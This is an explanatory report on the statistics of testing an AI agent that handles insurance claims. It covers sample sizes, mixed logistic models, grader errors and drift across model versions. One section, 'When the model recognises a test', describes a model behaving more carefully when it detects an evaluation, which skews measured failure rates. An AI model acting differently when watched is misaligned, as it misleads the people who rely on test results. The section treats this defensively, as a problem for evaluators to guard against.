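Detecting a doubling of a low failure rate takes about 23 failures at one level and 46 at the other. If failures are ten times rarer, collecting that many takes ten times as many runs. With 8,000 independent runs per level, the insurer could distinguish a 1% failure rate from 1.5%, but not 0.1% from 0.2%.

If n independent runs produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, or 1% for 300 runs. The usual standard error, which is based on the central limit theorem, would be zero, wrongly suggesting that the component could never fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that error bars based on this theorem are inadequate for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. These error bars can also be inadequate for larger tests when failures are rare.

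### Why repeats of one claim count for less

Running one claim ten times provides less information than running ten claims once, because the ten runs share whatever makes that claim easy or hard. Miller splits the variance of an average score into two parts:

variance of the average = (variance between items + variance between runs of one item / K) / number of items

Running each item K times reduces only the part of the variance that comes from randomness between runs of the same item. In Miller's example, the items' pass rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Compared with one run per item, two runs reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. Under the same assumption, ten runs on each of 200 claims give only as precise an estimate as single runs on 500 claims.

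Repeated runs can add even less information for agents. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), which presents a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that on most GAIA tasks, models either passed every attempt or failed every attempt. If results on each claim never varied between runs, ten runs on each of 200 claims would provide no more information about the average failure rate than one run on each.

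Related items cause a similar problem. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller allowed for this grouping, the standard error of an Anthropic model's score was about three times as large, so the questions gave only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. An insurer should also group claims from the same flood or repair shop.

Using the same claims at both levels of a condition can reduce the number needed per level, because much of the variation between claims cancels. Suppose blur raises the failure rate from 1% to 2%, and every claim that fails with a clear scan also fails with a blurred one. The experiment would then need about 780 claims, each run once at both levels, instead of 2,300 different claims per level. If failure at one level is unrelated to failure at the other, using the same claims does not reduce the number needed per level.

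The engineers still need repeats to tell unlucky runs from difficult claims. They could run all 1,000 claims once in each of the 16 setups, then run 100 of them four more times in each setup, which makes 22,400 runs. At 20 cents a run, that would cost about $4,500. But Luettgau and colleagues note that a single task in some benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars in tokens. At $100 a run, the same experiment would cost about $2.2 million, so the insurer would have to run a smaller experiment and accept less precise estimates.

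### From results to odds ratios

The engineers analyse all the runs together with a logistic regression:

log-odds of failure = b₀ + b_A × A + ... + b_G × G + claim term + wording term + repeat term

Each letter from A to G is 1 if that condition is adverse and 0 otherwise. The coefficients are log odds ratios, so a b_B of 1.1 means that blur multiplies the odds of failure by exp(1.1), or about 3. The last three terms are random effects, and the software estimates a typical spread for each. The claim term allows some claims to be harder than others. The wording term does the same for the five prompts, though five prompts can give only a rough estimate of how much wording matters. All repeats of one claim in one setup share a repeat term, which allows them to have the same outcome more often than chance would predict.

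To test whether long files and blur interact, the engineers add the term b_AB × A × B to the regression. Blur multiplies the odds ratio for long files by exp(b_AB). Estimating this factor as precisely as a single odds ratio takes about four times as many runs, which the engineers can get by running the 1,000 claims in 64 setups instead of 16.

A condition's effect can also differ from claim to claim. The engineers can let b_B vary between claims and estimate its spread, which shows whether a single multiplier is useful. If the typical odds ratio is 2 and the standard deviation of b_B is 0.2, 95% of claims have an odds ratio between about 1.4 and 3.0. If the standard deviation is 1.2, the range is about 0.2 to 21, and the typical odds ratio is a poor guide to the effect on any one claim.

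The fitted odds ratio applies to individual claims, so the engineers can't apply it directly to the average failure rate. Suppose half the claims fail 1% of the time, half fail 50% of the time, and a condition multiplies the odds of failure by 5 for both. The failure rates rise to 4.8% and 83%, and the average rises from 25.5% to 44%. The odds calculated from the average rate rise by a factor of only 2.3, so multiplying them by 5 would overestimate the new average at 63%. For a fault tree, the engineers should calculate the new rate for each kind of claim and then average the rates.

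### Two ways to fit the model

Miller's guide covers averages and differences between two sets of scores. Hierarchical models handle more conditions and groups at once. HiBayES fits these models with Bayesian methods, which update initial assumptions about plausible values with the data. It also uses partial pooling, which moves the estimate for a group with few results toward those for related groups.

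Luettgau and colleagues demonstrated this on 11,650 GAIA results from four models. They modelled the effect of reasoning effort separately for each model and difficulty level, and gave each task its own success rate because so many tasks had only passes or only failures. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek report that a model that similarly allows for extra variation fits results from a maths competition and a tool-use benchmark much better than ordinary binomial sampling does.

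*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared four methods, including HiBayES. Methods that ignored the grouping of results gave biased estimates, which could make models look different when they weren't. HiBayES's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from resampling whole groups.

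In HiBayES, Luettgau and colleagues treat two models as equivalent if the narrower of their uncertainty intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. This rule is unsafe for small tests. A model that answers nine of ten questions correctly has an interval of roughly 59% to 98%, which would contain the narrow interval of almost any good model. For a condition effect, the engineers should instead decide beforehand which odds ratios are close enough to 1 to ignore, and check whether the whole interval for the odds ratio falls in that range.

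Averages from such models also need careful interpretation. In one HiBayES example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. Pooling all the answers gives 78%, because the data include far more reasoning questions. The HiBayES estimate of overall performance is midway between the two domains. Neither figure reflects a particular user's mix of work, and *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* criticises both HiBayES and Miller's method for leaving out this operational profile.

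The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also recommends considering mixed models, which are regressions with random effects. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, applied them to 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all questions of that kind. An insurer needs the second measure for future claims. Its error bars are wider because they include the uncertainty from which questions were chosen. Mixed models often gave narrower error bars than simple averages, but they require more assumptions.

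How much results vary between questions, and between runs of the same question, can show whether an experiment needs more questions or more repeats. In NIST's example, models averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic questions. Results varied more between questions in the table set, and more between runs of the same question in the logic set. Adding questions would therefore help more with the table set, and adding repeats would help more with the logic set.

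The engineers should decide which effects to test before they see the results. Seven main effects and 21 pairwise interactions make 28 tests, so at a 5% significance level about 1.4 would look significant by chance even if no condition had any effect. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), which used mixed logistic models to study crossed conditions, corrected its main tests for multiple comparisons and labelled the rest exploratory.

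### A precedent with 15 models

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* comes close to this kind of experiment, but it changed one type of condition at a time. The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran 165 GAIA tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench five times each without changes. Besides the paraphrases and broken tools described earlier, they tested format changes such as renamed fields and different date styles.

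Most models lost little accuracy when formats changed, as when tools broke. Paraphrasing barely affected most of the leading models on τ-bench but greatly reduced the accuracy of several on GAIA, so a single multiplier for rewording would not fit both benchmarks. The researchers suggest that τ-bench allows few valid sequences of actions, which limits the harm from a misunderstanding, while an agent that misreads a GAIA question can end up on an entirely different web search.

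Agents often failed some runs of tasks they could solve, even though the researchers had set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Across 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly.

The good results on tool faults may partly reflect a mild test. The software started a fault on 20% of calls, but its published code retries each faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive retries. A fault survives all three retries with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%, so only about 2.1% of calls return a fault to the agent. An agent that makes ten calls would encounter a fault in about 19% of its runs.

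The τ-bench results also include too few runs to measure small effects, with five on each of 26 tasks, or 130 in total. Even if all the runs were independent, the test could reliably distinguish a 10% failure rate only from a rate of about 23% or more. The study still provides a practical template for creating faults, paraphrases and format changes. An insurer could test every combination of the three, with each either present or absent, in eight setups.

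### When the model recognises a test

A language model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. If this makes it more careful by the same amount in every setup, the measured base rate of failure will be too low, but the odds ratios may still be right. The odds ratios will be wrong if one level of a condition looks more artificial than the other. For example, a claim file padded with unrelated letters might look more artificial than an unpadded one.

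Suppose a model fails in 2% of ordinary runs in real use, padding doubles the odds of failure, and recognising a test halves them. If the model recognises 20% of ordinary runs and 80% of padded ones as tests, the measured failure rates are 1.8% and 2.4%. The odds ratio for padding then appears to be 1.3 instead of 2.

Realistic materials reduce this problem. The engineers can use letters from real files and scans that customers sent, and compare the results with an audit of live claims under similar conditions. As an eighth condition, they can also tell the model that it is taking a test. A difference in results would show that the model responds to such a message, but finding none wouldn't prove that it never recognises tests on its own.

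The engineers should also use unpublished claims, which the model is unlikely to have memorised. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, lists benchmark contamination among the major threats to AI evaluation.

### When the grader makes mistakes

Engineers can't read 22,400 answers, so they often have another language model grade them. Automated evaluation allows large tests and treats different models consistently, according to NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, but a consistent grader can still be wrong.

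Grading errors usually make a condition look less harmful when they are equally common at both levels. Suppose a grader catches 90% of real failures and wrongly fails 1% of correct answers. A true failure rate of 1% then appears as 1.9%, and a true rate of 2% appears as 2.8%. The measured ratio is 1.5 instead of 2. If the engineers know both error rates, they can recover the true failure rate:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

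The grader's error rates may also differ between setups. If the grader reads the same scan as the agent, it may miss more failures when the scan is blurred. If the model that checks answers in condition G also grades them, it will miss the same mistakes twice and make checking look more effective than it is. The grader should be a different model from the checker and have a clear copy of the file and the correct amount.

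People should grade a sample of answers from every setup, including answers that the automated grader passed. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes software that uses such human labels to correct the automated scores and requires at least 15 labels. That is far too few when failures are rare. At a 1% failure rate, 15 randomly chosen answers would include no failures 86% of the time, so engineers couldn't tell how often the grader misses a failure.

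Answer keys contain errors too. The agent reliability study used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. Removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy considerably. It also made the agents' stated confidence look better calibrated, because an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

### How long the estimates last

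The estimated effects describe the version of the component that the engineers tested. No published study appears to run the same crossed design on successive versions of a model to see whether the odds ratios stay the same. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) compares versions of Gemini on 428 items with a mixed model, but it measures changes in accuracy, not in condition effects.

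The indirect evidence is mixed. In the agent reliability study, the newest models were generally somewhat less sensitive to paraphrasing, but their consistency barely improved. In the tests of scattered instructions, some newer models lost more performance than GPT-4o and others lost less. An insurer therefore shouldn't assume that an old odds ratio still holds after an upgrade, or that it has shrunk because the new model is better.

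An old estimate can still reduce the amount of new testing. Suppose blur had an odds ratio of 2 in the old version, with a standard error of 0.15 on the log scale. A small test of the new version gives an odds ratio of 4, with a standard error of 0.4. How much weight the old result deserves depends on how much the log odds ratio usually changes between versions:

| Assumed standard deviation of the change | Combined odds ratio for the new version |
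|---|---|
| 0 (no change) | 2.2 |
| 0.2 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 3.1 |
| 1.0 | 3.6 |

If the insurer assumes the effects didn't change between versions, the large old study almost cancels out the warning from the new test. The insurer can only learn how much these effects usually change by testing several versions, so it should keep the claims, prompts and test software, and rerun at least the 16-setup fraction on a smaller set of claims after each upgrade.

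*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* recommends automatic tests that trigger an alert when reliability changes significantly. If the insurer tested for unannounced updates with 50 ordinary claims a week, the sample would be too small, because a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2% would add an average of only one failure every two weeks. The insurer could instead use claims that the agent fails about half the time, because a given change in the odds of failure changes the failure rate most on such claims. They can show that the component has changed, but the insurer would need a new sample of ordinary claims to estimate the new failure rate in ordinary use.
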